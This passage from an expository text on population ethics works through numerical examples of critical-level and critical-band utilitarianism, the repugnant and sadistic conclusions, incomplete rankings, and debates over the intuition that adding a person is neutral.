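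A population of a million people in torment is therefore better than some larger population of people whose lives are worth living. With a transformation g, each person's loss is g(1) − g(0.5) instead of 0.5, and the argument is otherwise the same.

Giving up the axiom of non-negative critical levels would not help, because the argument never uses it. Weakening the existence of critical levels doesn't help much either, since Blackorby and colleagues require only that one population of each size has a critical level. Within the framework, we can resolve the conflict only by accepting one of the two conclusions or by letting the utilities of unaffected people influence the ranking.

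### Can a ranking without independence avoid both?

By giving up independence, the restricted rankings avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion about whole populations. But they still imply Arrhenius's version of the sadistic conclusion, which is about additions to a population. Bossert and colleagues cite a theorem from Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's 2005 book that, under a mild regularity condition, no ranking that orders populations of the same size by total utility can avoid both the repugnant conclusion and Arrhenius's version.

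A short example shows why. Suppose such a ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion because (100, 100) is at least as good as any larger number of people at 1. Now start with one person at 300 and consider two additions:

- Adding one person at −1 gives a total of 299 for two people. This is better than (100, 100), whose total is 200.
- Adding a thousand people at 0.5 gives a total of 800 for 1,001 people. This is worse than 1,001 people at 1, who are no better than (100, 100).

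By transitivity, adding the person at −1 is better than adding the thousand people at 0.5. The example does not depend on critical levels or on how the ranking handles bad populations, so adjusting either cannot avoid this result.

The regularity condition is meant to exclude a special case. Bossert and colleagues describe a ranking that places every one-person history above every history with more people and otherwise goes by total utility. It avoids both conclusions because only one-person populations rank above all larger ones, however many people those contain, and adding anyone to a one-person population means it no longer has one member. Nobody would seriously adopt this ranking, since it places one person in agony above two happy people.

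Their own theorem does not assume that the ranking uses totals at each size. They define a *generalized variable-value principle* as any ordering that ranks uniform populations by f(n)(a − γ), where n is the population size, a is everyone's utility, γ is a reference level, and f is positive and never falls as n grows. The definition covers total, average, number-dampened and critical-level utilitarianism, as well as rankings that use the median instead of the average.

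They add a *limit property*. If you add more and more people at some utility κ to any group, the result must eventually rank between a uniform population slightly above κ and one slightly below it. A few unusual lives therefore stop mattering once the rest of the population is large enough. Bossert and colleagues prove that any generalized variable-value principle that has the limit property and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion about additions.

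A ranking can escape this theorem by letting a few people matter however large the population is, but the known examples are unattractive. The philosopher Theodore Sider described one that gives the happiest person full weight, the next happiest a fraction k of that weight, the next k², and so on. It treats negative lives the same way, starting with the worst. Adding a neutral life never changes the value, so every critical level is 0. This ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion and both versions of the sadistic conclusion.

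But the ranking favours inequality. If k is 0.9, (10, 10) has a value of 19 and (12, 7.9) has a value of 19.11, so the ranking counts the second as better, even though its total is lower and it is less equal. For this reason, Sider did not endorse the ranking.

Asheim and Zuber's ranking also lacks the limit property, because it gives most weight to the worst off. But Bossert and colleagues prove that it still implies the sadistic conclusion about additions, whatever β and the reference level are. Suppose β is 0.9, the reference level is 0, and the population is one person at 100. Adding someone at −1 gives a value of 80.1. Adding two people at 1 gives 74.6, because the person at 100 is then third from the bottom instead of second, and so gets less weight.

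A more recent ordering, from Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2022), seems to do better. It avoids the repugnant conclusion and Arrhenius's sadistic conclusion while satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto, extended continuity and a condition against favouring inequality. Its value function has two parts. The first rises towards an upper bound as total utility, possibly after a transformation, increases. The second is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n utilities, but it counts as zero if anyone's utility is zero or less.

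The first part limits how much value a larger population can add, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. The second part prevents the sadistic conclusion, since adding anyone with a negative utility eliminates it. The ordering also has critical levels. If everyone's utility is positive, adding a neutral life makes things worse and adding a sufficiently good one makes them better, so adding a life at some level in between leaves the value the same. The ordering violates utility independence, as the theorem implies it must.

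But a single neutral life can remove most of the value of a vast and happy population. If the first part is 1 − e⁻ᵀ, where T is total utility, a trillion people at utility 10 have a value of about 11. Adding one person at 0 reduces the geometric mean to zero and the value to about 1. One person alone at utility 1 has a value of about 1.6, so the ordering ranks that history above the one with a trillion happy lives and one neutral life. Adding more neutral lives changes nothing. Sakamoto describes the effect on a "galactic utopia" and considers the ordering unacceptable.

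Sakamoto then strengthens both requirements. The new condition against sadism requires that adding a better group always be better than adding a worse one, and that adding equally good groups be equally good. This is existence independence, although Sakamoto calls it utility independence. The new condition against repugnance rules out a utility level at which enough lives would outrank any population, however happy. If at least one population has a critical level, no ordering can satisfy both conditions together with two weak requirements about equality and raising everyone's utility.

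Giving up critical levels entirely makes the stronger conditions compatible. Sakamoto proves this with an ordering that ranks every smaller population above every larger one, however bad the lives in the smaller one are. This ordering meets the new condition against sadism only because the condition uses the ranking itself to determine which groups are better, and it still implies both original versions of the sadistic conclusion. Sakamoto rejects this ordering too.

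### Is a positive critical level worth its cost?

Blackorby and colleagues would keep existence independence and a positive critical level, and accept the sadistic conclusion. If they had to avoid both conclusions about whole populations, they would choose restricted critical-level utilitarianism. They reject restricted average utilitarianism because a trivial rise in average utility can still outweigh any number of good lives. To use the other restricted number-dampened rankings that avoid both conclusions, someone must decide which populations count as small. Number-sensitive critical levels raise the same difficulty.

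Their first defence of the positive level is that the sadistic conclusion adds nothing new. With α at 30, one person at 10 has a value of −20 and one person at −30 has a value of −60, so the first is better, as it should be. Adding a second, third and fourth person at 10 lowers the value from −20 to −40, −60 and −80. The ranking already implies that each addition makes things worse, so it should be no surprise that enough of them produce something worse than one bad life.

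This is a fair account of where the conclusion comes from, but a critic will also reject the steps. Arrhenius challenges them with a case that involves no bad lives. Suppose ten childless people have utilities of 10. In another history, they have ten children who make them happier, and all twenty people have utilities of 19. Everybody in the second history is better off than anybody in the first, there is no inequality, and both the total and the average are higher. But with α at 30, the first history has a value of −200 and the second −220, so the childless history ranks higher.

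The second defence is that we use a ranking to pick the best available history. If any available history has average utility above α, the best one does too. The choice then never depends on how a history full of lives between 0 and α compares with one full of bad lives. Blackorby and colleagues conclude that we need not worry about the sadistic conclusion when average utility is above the critical level.

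That works for their own definition but not for Arrhenius's. Suppose that the only available histories are (100, −1) and (100, 1, 1). With a critical level of 30, critical-level utilitarianism gives them values of 39 and 12, so it ranks the history with the bad life above the one with two lives worth living. The restricted version gives the same ranking because the average utilities, 49.5 and 34, are both above 30.

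Broome objects in *The Welfare Economics of Population* that no single critical level is in the right place. He starts from the intuition that adding a person with a good life is neutral in itself. Suppose α is 30 and the existing people are at (50, 50). Adding a person at 31 raises the value by 1, so the addition is still an improvement if the existing people lose 0.9 between them. Broome thinks most of us would deny that people ought to make sacrifices just so that somebody else can exist. We might make an exception for a supremely happy life, so the critical level would have to be very high.

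A high level causes the opposite problem. If α is 80 and a life at 40 is modestly good, adding such a life lowers the value by 40. It would be better for the existing people to lose a total of 39 units than for this person to exist, although the person's life would be good and would harm nobody. Broome therefore argues that any level below a very good life is too low, and any level above a modestly good one is too high.

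Sakamoto reaches a similar dilemma without assuming that adding people is neutral. With a fixed critical level, enough people slightly above it are better than any population, however happy, which is hard to accept if the level is low. One person exactly at the level is also better than any number of people slightly below it, which is hard to accept if the level is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also argues that every view with a fixed level leads to some repugnant or sadistic conclusion.

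The force of Broome's version depends on whether one shares the intuition behind it. Someone who thinks that creating a good life makes the world better will accept some sacrifice for it, and can keep a low level. Letting the level vary from one population to another doesn't help someone who does share the intuition, because in any given population it would still be worth a sacrifice to add a person just above the level or to prevent a life just below it.

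Broome accepts that a critical level must exist if every pair of histories can be ranked. Since he also thinks that no critical level is acceptable, he rejects completeness. Blackorby and colleagues explored incomplete rankings in 1996, following a suggestion of Parfit's. They replaced the single critical level with a band of levels at which the histories with and without an added person are unranked.

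## What happens if some pairs are left unranked?

A single critical level has to be more precise than our judgments usually are. Blackorby and colleagues read James Griffin's work on well-being as suggesting that we set the level where people can appreciate beauty, form deep relationships and accomplish something beyond staying alive. Many lives fit this description only in part, and we can't tell from it whether the level is 20 or 25. With a *critical band*, an interval of possible levels, we rank two populations of different sizes only when every level in the band gives the same ranking.

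### Checking every level in the band

Populations of the same size keep their complete ranking, by total utility or by the sum of transformed utilities. For populations of any sizes n and m, u R v if and only if

[g(u₁) − g(c)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(c)] ≥ [g(v₁) − g(c)] + … + [g(vₘ) − g(c)] for every c in Q,

where Q is the critical band. If n and m are equal, the terms in g(c) cancel and the band has no effect. If g leaves utilities unchanged, the theory is *critical-band utilitarianism*, which Blackorby and colleagues originally called incomplete critical-level utilitarianism.

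At critical level c, (10, 10) has a value of 20 − 2c and (7, 7, 7) has a value of 21 − 3c. The values are equal when c is 1, so the verdict depends on where the band lies:

| Critical band | Values at the lower end | Values at the upper end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 20 and 21 | 19 and 19.5 | (7, 7, 7) is better |
| [0, 3] | 20 and 21 | 14 and 12 | unranked |
| [2, 5] | 16 and 15 | 10 and 6 | (10, 10) is better |

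We only need to check the two ends of the band, because the gap between the values changes at a constant rate as c rises.

For the same reason, populations of different sizes can never be equally good, since they would have to tie at every level in the band. Each time c rises by 1, the larger population's value falls relative to the smaller one's by one unit for each extra person, so the two can tie at one level at most. The theory therefore gives up the existence of critical levels as well as completeness.

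Adding a group of people can leave a history unranked against the original even when adding any one of them alone would make it better or worse. If the band is [0, 30], adding someone at −10 makes a history worse and adding someone at 40 makes it better. Adding both leaves the result unranked against the original, because their average utility, 15, is inside the band.

### Why the unranked additions form an interval

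The *critical set* of a population contains the utility levels at which adding one person gives a history that is unranked against the original. Blackorby and colleagues prove from strong Pareto and transitivity that this set is an interval.

Suppose that adding a person to u at 1 or at 3 gives an unranked history, but that adding the person at 2 does not. Then (u, 2) and u are ranked, and there are two possibilities:

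- If (u, 2) is at least as good as u, then (u, 3) is better than u, because strong Pareto makes (u, 3) better than (u, 2). But we assumed that (u, 3) and u are unranked.
- If u is at least as good as (u, 2), then u is better than (u, 1), because (u, 2) is better than (u, 1). But we assumed that (u, 1) and u are unranked.

The same argument works for any three levels, so the critical set has no gaps. Adding a person whose level is above the set makes a history better, and adding one whose level is below it makes a history worse.

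Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show in *The structure of critical sets* that, given transitivity, a condition weaker than strong Pareto is enough to make the unranked levels form an interval. The condition requires only that raising people's utilities always produces a history at least as good as the original. Even a theory that ranks histories by the number of people above a sufficiency threshold satisfies it. The interval therefore doesn't depend on adding up utilities, and a critic who wants scattered unranked levels would have to reject transitivity or deny that a history remains at least as good when someone's well-being rises.

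### Which axioms lead to a critical band?

Three axioms about adding people, together with generalized utilitarianism for populations of the same size, lead to the formula above. Blackorby and colleagues name them as follows:

- *Critical-set population principle*: every population has a critical set that is non-empty and bounded.
- *Critical-set extension*: if we add several people one at a time, each at a utility in the critical set of the population they join, the final history is unranked against the original.
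- *Critical-set independence*: every population has the same critical set.

The extension principle needs a separate axiom because being unranked is not transitive. With a band of [0, 3], (10, 10) is unranked against both (10, 10, 2.5) and (10, 10, 1), but (10, 10, 2.5) is better than (10, 10, 1) by strong Pareto.

Independence follows from existence independence and anonymity, by the same argument that gives every population the same critical level.

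The theorem's proof uses padding again. Suppose the band is [2, 5]. Padding (10, 10) with someone at 1.5, just below the band, makes it worse. The result, (10, 10, 1.5), is still better than (7, 7, 7), because its total is 21.5, against 21. By transitivity, (10, 10) is better than (7, 7, 7).

If the band is [0, 3], we pad at the level where the two populations tie:

1. (7, 7, 7) I (10, 10, 1), because both totals are 21.
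2. (10, 10, 1) N (10, 10), because 1 is in the critical set.
3. Therefore (7, 7, 7) N (10, 10). If these two were ranked, transitivity would rank (10, 10, 1) against (10, 10) in the same way.

When the populations differ in size by more than one person, we need the extension principle for step 2. For example, to compare (10, 10) with (6, 6, 6, 6), we add two people at level 2 to the first population, and must know that (10, 10, 2, 2) is unranked against (10, 10).

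In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) derive the same family in another way, from conditions on how to rank lotteries over histories. Each critical level gives its own value function, and one lottery is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high under every one of these functions. Adding one further condition on lotteries would make the ranking complete again.

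### Choosing when the ranking is incomplete

An incomplete ranking may not pick out a best option, but it can still rule out any option that is worse than another available one. The options that remain are *undominated*. Since the ranking is complete within each population size, we can find the best option of each size and then compare only those.

Blackorby and colleagues apply this to a society that chooses its population size, n, and divides 24 units of income among its members. Someone with income I has a utility of 1 − 1/I, so an income of 1 gives a neutral life. Because extra income adds less and less utility, an equal division is best for any n. Each person then has a utility of 1 − n/24, and the population's value at critical level c is n(1 − n/24 − c).

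This value is highest when n = 12(1 − c). Total utilitarianism, with c at 0, therefore recommends 12 people. If the band is [1/4, 3/4], the best size is 9 at the lower end and 3 at the upper end:

| People | Income each | Utility each | Value at c = 1/4 | Value at c = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.917 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.67 | 0.625 | 3.375 | −1.125 |
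| 10 | 2.4 | 0.583 | 3.333 | −1.667 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | −3 |

At both ends of the band, a population of two is worse than one of three, and a population of ten is worse than one of nine, so the undominated populations are those with three to nine people. This excludes the total utilitarian choice, but the remaining populations differ by up to a factor of three in size and in income per person, and the ranking gives no reason to choose among them.

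In this example, every undominated size is best at some level in the band. Six people are best when c is 1/2, for instance. We could therefore choose any undominated size by picking a level from the band and maximising. This doesn't always work, as Blackorby and colleagues show with three histories and a band of [0, 30]:

| History | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 20 | Value at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
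| (140, 140) | 280 | 240 | 220 |
| (99, 99, 99) | 297 | 237 | 207 |
| (80, 80, 80, 80) | 320 | 240 | 200 |

All three histories are undominated. The three-person history has a higher value than the first at c = 0 and a higher value than the last at c = 30, so neither of the others is better than it at every critical level. But it is never best, because it matches or exceeds the first only at levels of 17 or below, and the last only at levels of 23 or above.

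Whether choosing (99, 99, 99) is a mistake depends on what the band represents. If exactly one level in the band is correct and we don't know which, we can be sure that some available history is better. If no level is uniquely correct and the pairs are incomparable, no available history is better. The formula is the same in both cases, so the formula alone doesn't determine which options are acceptable.

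Blackorby and colleagues prove that this problem cannot arise if the sizes that are best at some level form an unbroken run. In their example, those sizes are 2 and 4, with a gap at 3. They also state the theorem for unbroken runs of *undominated* sizes, but the same example refutes that version, because sizes 2, 3 and 4 are all undominated and the problem still arises.

### Critical bands and critical ranges

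For almost thirty years, philosophers and economists treated two slightly different theories as one. Under critical-band utilitarianism, a population is at least as good as one of a different size if its value is *at least as high* at every level in the interval. *Critical-range utilitarianism*, which Wlodek Rabinowicz and other philosophers developed, requires a *strictly higher* value at every level. Rabinowicz described the theories as formally identical, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had used both formulations in 1996.

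Suppose the interval of critical levels is [0, 2] and we add a person at wellbeing level 2. At critical level c, the addition changes the value by 2 − c, which is positive for every c below 2 and zero at c = 2. The new history is better under the critical band because its value is at least as high at every critical level. Under the critical range, the tie at c = 2 leaves the two histories unranked.

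Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical-band and critical-range theories coincide only when the interval is open, meaning that it contains neither of its ends. Under a critical band, including the ends makes no difference, because the critical set is always the open interval between them. Under a critical range, the critical set is the interval itself, so including an end leaves more pairs unranked.

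The theories differ only when two populations tie at an end of the interval, but one such case matters ethically. If the interval is [0, 30], adding a neutral life makes a history worse under the critical band, while under the critical range the histories with and without that life are unranked. Someone who thinks a neutral life can't make the world worse therefore has a reason to prefer the range or to start the band below zero.

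Bossert and colleagues favour open critical sets. They argue that if adding a person at some level has no positive or negative value in itself, neither does adding one at a level very close to it. This would fail if the critical set included an endpoint, because adding someone at a level just beyond that endpoint would be better or worse than not adding them.

Extended continuity supports the same conclusion. Under a closed critical range of [0, 2], the histories (10, 10, 2.1), (10, 10, 2.01) and so on are all better than (10, 10), but their limit, (10, 10, 2), is unranked against (10, 10). A critical band avoids this jump because it ranks (10, 10, 2) above (10, 10).

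### Requiring a minimum lead

A critical band is one way to require a larger difference in value before ranking populations of different sizes. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) study the general case. They calculate each population's value by critical-level utilitarianism with one fixed level, α. One population is at least as good as another if its value is higher by at least h(k), where k is the difference in size. In some versions, the lead must exceed h(k). The required lead is zero for populations of the same size, so their ranking stays complete.

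Transitivity limits the choice of h. Suppose a lead of 10 is enough when the sizes differ by one. If four people lead three by 10, and those three lead two by 10, the four lead the two by 20. A lead of 20 must therefore be enough when the sizes differ by two. In general, for any three sizes n, m and l,

h(|n − m|) + h(|m − l|) ≥ h(|n − l|).

If the required lead is *proportional* to the difference in size, h(k) = βk, the result is critical-band utilitarianism with the band [α − β, α + β]. For example, if α and β are both 15, the band is [0, 30]. To be better, a larger population must lead by 15 units of value for each additional person, which has the same effect as raising the critical level to 30, the top of the band. A smaller population must lead by 15 units for each person it lacks, which has the same effect as lowering the critical level to 0, the bottom of the band.

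If the required lead is a *constant*, δ, the unranked interval shrinks as we add more people. The table shows the utilities at which adding k people, all equally well off, gives an unranked history when α, β and δ are all 15:

| People added | Proportional lead | Constant lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 0 and 30 | between 0 and 30 |
| 3 | between 0 and 30 | between 10 and 20 |
| 15 | between 0 and 30 | between 14 and 16 |

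With a constant lead, adding one person at 20 gives an unranked history, but adding three people at 20 gives a better one, which violates critical-set extension. But both kinds of ranking satisfy existence independence, because unaffected people change neither the difference in value nor the difference in size.

Bossert and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of lead with one axiom each. The lead must be proportional if copying both populations the same number of times never changes how they rank. This axiom is weaker than replication invariance, which makes a population exactly as good as its copies. The lead must be constant if adding a person at α to the larger population never changes how the two populations rank.

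The choice between a constant and a proportional lead depends on why some pairs are unranked. If the reason is uncertainty about the critical level, each additional person adds to it, which supports a proportional lead. Bossert and colleagues compare their approach to models of individual choice in which people can't distinguish options of nearly equal value. That comparison would fit a constant lead better, but it explains only why we might fail to see which history is better, not why neither history is better. It also doesn't explain why the smallest difference is enough to rank two populations of a billion each, while adding one person to either requires a lead of 15.

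### Do unranked pairs avoid the bad conclusions?

A critical band is attractive mainly because it can avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion about additions. With odd exceptions, complete rankings that use total utility at each size can't avoid both. A band of [0, 30] avoids the repugnant conclusion because, at a critical level of 30, each life at utility 1 lowers a population's value, so no number of such lives is better than a population with excellent lives. It avoids the sadistic conclusion because, at a critical level of 0, adding lives worth living is always better than adding lives not worth living. For the same reason, adding lives worth living never makes a history worse.

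A constant required lead can't avoid both. If α and δ are 15, adding one person at −1 changes the value by −16, and adding four people at 1 changes it by −56. Adding the bad life is therefore better by 40, more than the required 15. Bossert and colleagues show that a ranking avoids this conclusion only if the required lead is at least k times the absolute value of α. A constant required lead meets that condition for every k only when α is 0.

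But if α is 0, a constant lead implies the repugnant conclusion. If δ is 1, for example, 2,100 people at 0.01 are better than (10, 10), because their totals are 21 and 20. A large enough population at any positive utility has the required lead over any given population. Bossert and colleagues state that any positive lead avoids the repugnant conclusion when α is 0, but this example shows that their condition is too weak. The required lead must grow at least in proportion to the number of extra people, as it does with a critical band.

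Bands avoid these conclusions by leaving pairs unranked, which many people will find too weak. With the band [0, 30], (100, 100) is neither better nor worse than a thousand people at 1, because its value is lower at a critical level of 0 (200 against 1,000) and higher at a level of 30 (140 against −29,000). Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion clearly false probably thinks that the two excellent lives are better.

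Gustafsson (2020) makes a similar complaint about bad lives in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*. The standard critical-range theory implies the *weak sadistic conclusion*, that for any population of bad lives, some population of good lives is not better. As we saw, one person at −30 ranks above four people at 10 when the critical level is 30. A level of 0 reverses the order, so a range of [0, 30] leaves the two histories unranked, although only the four people have lives worth living.

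Gustafsson's solution is to call some lives "undistinguished", meaning neither good, bad nor neutral. If these are exactly the lives in the critical range, every good life is above the range and every bad life is below it. A population of good lives then has a higher value than a population of bad ones at every level in the range. But we must then give up marking the boundary between good and bad lives with a single zero, and accept that the four people at 10 do not have good lives.

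### Are populations of the same size always comparable?

So far, incompleteness has arisen only between populations of different sizes. Thornley objects to this restriction in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. A critical range alone can't explain why two lives, or two populations of the same size, might be incomparable.

Thornley proposes instead that the amount of a good thing needed to outweigh a given amount of a bad thing is imprecise. Suppose one life contains 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain, while another contains 3 units of pleasure and no pain. If a unit of pain offsets between 1 and 2 units of pleasure, the first life has a net value between 2 and 6, and the second has a value of 3. The first life is then neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the second, so even two one-person histories can be unranked.

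Disagreement about inequality can have the same effect. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, drop completeness because people disagree about how much priority to give the worse off, for instance in environmental policy or pandemic response. Suppose we rank one history above another only when it has both the higher total and the higher sum of square roots. Then (16, 4) and (9.5, 9.5) are unranked, because the first has the higher total, 20 to 19, but the second has the higher sum of square roots, about 6.16 to 6.

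Some results about critical sets hold without completeness within each size. The proof that the critical set is an interval still works, because it uses only strong Pareto and transitivity. The characterisation theorem no longer follows, because its proof needs a welfare level at which one population, once padded, is exactly as good as another of the same size. If populations of the same size can be unranked, such a level may not exist.

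## Can unranked pairs capture the idea that adding a person is neutral?

Many people share the view Jan Narveson expressed in 1973, that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the *intuition of neutrality* and treats it as a claim about goodness. Over a wide range of lifetime well-being, a history with an extra person is neither better nor worse than the same history without that person. Adding a life full of suffering is still bad, and adding a superb one may be good.

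We rely all the time on the intuition that adding a person is neutral. Safer roads save people who then have children and grandchildren, and the total well-being of these descendants usually far exceeds that of the people saved. Yet Broome knows of no economist who counts the descendants when valuing road safety. A shortage of resources can't explain the omission, because the existing people we work hard to keep alive use resources too.

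A critical band seems to capture the intuition that adding a person is neutral. In 1996 Broome preferred giving up completeness to accepting a single critical level, but by 2005 he thought that even an incomplete ranking couldn't capture the intuition.

### Why neutral can't mean equally good

Strong Pareto and transitivity allow each population at most one critical level. Adding a person therefore can't be neutral over a range of levels if "neutral" has its simplest meaning, that the addition leaves a history exactly as good as before.

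Unranked pairs can capture the idea that adding a person is neutral. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 30 and the existing population is one person at welfare level 50. Then (50, 10) and (50, 20) can both be unranked against (50), even though (50, 20) is better than (50, 10).

### How a neutral addition absorbs a loss

Now suppose that the person at 50 loses 5 when the new person arrives at 20. A bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall, so (45, 20) should be worse than (50). But under the critical band [0, 30] the two are unranked, because the value of (45, 20) is 15 higher at a critical level of 0 and 15 lower at a level of 30. They are also unranked for any other loss below 20. Similarly, if the existing person gains less than 10, the new history is still not better than the old one.

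Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". It doesn't depend on the critical-band formula:

1. (50, 1) is not worse than (50), because 1 is in the neutral range.
2. (45, 20) is better than (50, 1), because it has a higher total and less inequality.
3. If (50) were better than (45, 20), it would also be better than (50, 1), by transitivity. This contradicts step 1.

So (45, 20) is not worse than (50). Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, generalizes the argument. If we enlarge a history by adding people at the bottom of the neutral range, then any history that is better than the enlarged one and has the same number of people is not worse than the original, however much the original people have lost.

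How much they can lose depends on how we rank populations of the same size. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, compares (30, 40) with a history in which the same two people and a hundred others are all at 3. If 1 and 3 are both neutral levels, the second history is not worse, even though the first two people fall to 3. But Rabinowicz admits that step 2 is weaker here, since some people will deny that a hundred small gains outweigh two enormous losses.

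Broome's main example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people ever live, probably by more than the number killed, because every early death or migration affects a line of descendants. Suppose that ten million people lose 20 units each. With the band [0, 30], adding eleven million people at 20 is enough to make the histories with and without warming unranked, and so is having twenty-one million fewer people at 20. Broome thinks it absurd that warming might not be bad merely because it raises or lowers the population. Taxes and schooling also affect family size, so it would be pointless to work out whether a reform of either does more good than harm.

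Steele finds the absorbed gains even more disturbing. Some people think the neutral range has no upper limit, so that adding even a superb life is neutral. Then (80, 100) is not better than (50), because its value is lower at every critical level above 130. This holds even though the existing person gains 30 and the new person has a wonderful life. Lasting world peace may then also be no better than human extinction, although peace is far better for everyone now alive and their descendants would flourish.

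### Must something neutral leave other values alone?

Rabinowicz replies that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. In the weak sense, a change is neutral if, on its own, it makes a history neither better nor worse. In the strong sense, it must also leave other gains and losses with their full effect. Broome introduces the intuition in the weak sense, but his objection assumes the strong one. If adding a person left the history exactly as good as before, then adding a person while making someone else worse off would have to make the history worse. An unranked addition doesn't leave the history exactly as good, so we have no reason to expect the combined change to make it worse.

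Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, also defends only the weak claim, which he calls the core intuition. He points out that Broome's later formulation is much stronger, since it implies that when the added people are in the neutral range, a history is better if it is better for the existing people and worse if it is worse for them. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, likewise separates the core intuition from the requirement that neutrality not be greedy.

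No ranking that satisfies our earlier axioms can meet the stronger demand over a range of levels. If it did, (50.1, 10) would be better than (50), which would be better than (49.9, 20). By transitivity, a gain of 0.2 for one person would outweigh a loss of 10 for the other. We can make the gain as small as we like, so by continuity (50, 10) would be at least as good as (50, 20), which violates strong Pareto. The argument doesn't use completeness.

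Rabinowicz's distinction therefore gives us a consistent claim, but not the one we rely on when we ignore descendants in valuing road safety. That practice requires that population changes not affect the rest of the evaluation. Broome suggests that this part of the intuition may really be about our responsibilities. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better, and perhaps governments may ignore population in a similar way. This would be a claim about what we must do, which is compatible with a complete ranking of histories.

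### Incomparable, or on a par?

For those who keep the neutral range, the absorbed loss looks different depending on what "unranked" means:

| Reading | Is the ordering incomplete? | (50) against (45, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Yes | Nothing measures the new life against the loss |
| Parity | Yes, but the histories are comparable | They are roughly equal, or we may prefer either |
| Vagueness | No | One is at least as good, but it is indeterminate which |
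| Undistinguishedness | Yes | The new life is not neutral, so it can offset the loss |

If two histories are *incomparable*, they share no common scale, just as we can't say whether one person's height exceeds another's intelligence. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) attributes to the philosopher Ralf Bader the view that all populations of different sizes are incomparable. On this view, when a person is added, no loss to the existing people is large enough to make the outcome worse, and even (50) is not better than (−100, −100).

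Incomparability fits a bounded band less well. With the band [0, 30], (50, 40) is better than both (50) and (50, 20), so it is comparable with each. If comparability is transitive, as Nebel assumes, then (50) and (50, 20) must be comparable with each other, even though 20 is in the band. Nebel acknowledges that most people don't make this assumption.

The philosopher Ruth Chang introduced *parity* to describe things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Parfit called a similar idea imprecise equality. We can compare scientists with composers, since Einstein was a greater genius than many bad composers. But he may have been neither a greater nor a lesser genius than Bach. They were not exactly equal either, because one more masterpiece would not necessarily have made Bach the greater genius.

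On one version of parity, which Qizilbash calls *rough equality*, two things on a par may stay on a par after a small improvement to one of them, but any significant improvement makes that one better. Broome objects that the neutral range would then have to be very narrow, since going from 1 to 29 is surely a significant improvement in a life. Qizilbash replies that the range might cover all lives that are merely satisfactory, neither miserable nor flourishing, which is a wide variety. He also suggests that a significant improvement in one life might not be a significant improvement in the world. Finally, he considers a weaker version on which a significant change in one direction is enough to end parity, so the range could have no upper limit.

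Qizilbash once suggested that a neutral addition, understood as rough equality, could never justify a significant sacrifice of other values, which would limit the absorbed loss. He now doubts that the parity view should extend beyond cases where nobody else is affected. Restricting it to those cases doesn't avoid the problem, because the three-step argument above applied neutrality only to adding someone at 1 with the first person unaffected. The rest followed from transitivity and a comparison between two populations of the same size.

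Rabinowicz defines one history as better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two histories as on a par if we may prefer either. Each critical level in the neutral range gives a permissible ranking. Someone who uses a level of 10 prefers (45, 20) to (50), by 45 to 40, and someone who uses 20 prefers (50), by 30 to 25. Rabinowicz also allows more cautious rankings based on part of the range, which leave some pairs unranked. On this account the loss still matters, but we may reasonably disagree about whether the new life makes up for it.

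### Why would an extra life be hard to compare?

Broome also objects that it is ad hoc to say that adding a person creates an unranked pair. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting for France and staying with his mother. The options serve such different values that we can understand why neither is better, whereas adding a good life seems only to add more of one value.

Rabinowicz answers that we need no clash of values, because several preferences are permissible. This leaves open why they are permissible. In a passage that Qizilbash quotes, Broome replied that opposite preferences are fine in matters of taste but not in moral matters. Rabinowicz finds it dogmatic to insist on a single permissible ranking.

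Nebel agrees with Broome here and proposes a test. If two things are on a par, each must be better than the other in some way. Adding a good life that affects nobody else doesn't seem to make a history worse in any way. A defender could say that (50, 20) is worse than (50) "according to a critical level of 30", but Nebel compares this to saying that someone is a better president according to a particular pundit, which gives an opinion about who is better without identifying a way of being better.

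Qizilbash replies that one value can be enough for parity. Two excellent meals, one French and one Italian, may be on a par although both are valuable only for the pleasure they give. But the meals give different kinds of pleasure, and a defender of the neutral range still has to identify the corresponding difference between adding a person and not adding them.

Parfit first proposed that histories are less precisely comparable simply because they contain different numbers of people. Arrhenius argued that conflicts between values are a more likely source of imprecision, and he recounts in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Parfit adopted this view shortly before publishing his own paper. The new explanation is more plausible but supports neutrality less. It can leave populations of the same size unranked, and it gives no general reason why adding one ordinary life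 should leave the larger population unranked against the original.

### A single level with a vague location

Broome's own theory has one critical level, but its exact value is vague. He treats a statement as definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making "better" precise. Suppose the acceptable critical levels run from 0 to 30. Then (45, 20) is better than (50) at levels below 15, equally good at 15, and worse at higher levels. One of the histories is at least as good as the other at every level, so the ordering is definitely complete, although it is indeterminate which of the two is better.

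Broome accepts that on this theory, as with the band, adding a person can prevent a loss from making the outcome determinately worse. If 5 units are lost when someone is added at 20, it is indeterminate whether the result is worse. Broome doesn't count this against his theory, because he no longer claims that adding people is neutral. Rabinowicz asks why it should be more credible that the overall badness of global warming is indeterminate than that the histories with and without it are unranked. Broome concedes that choosing is equally difficult on both views.

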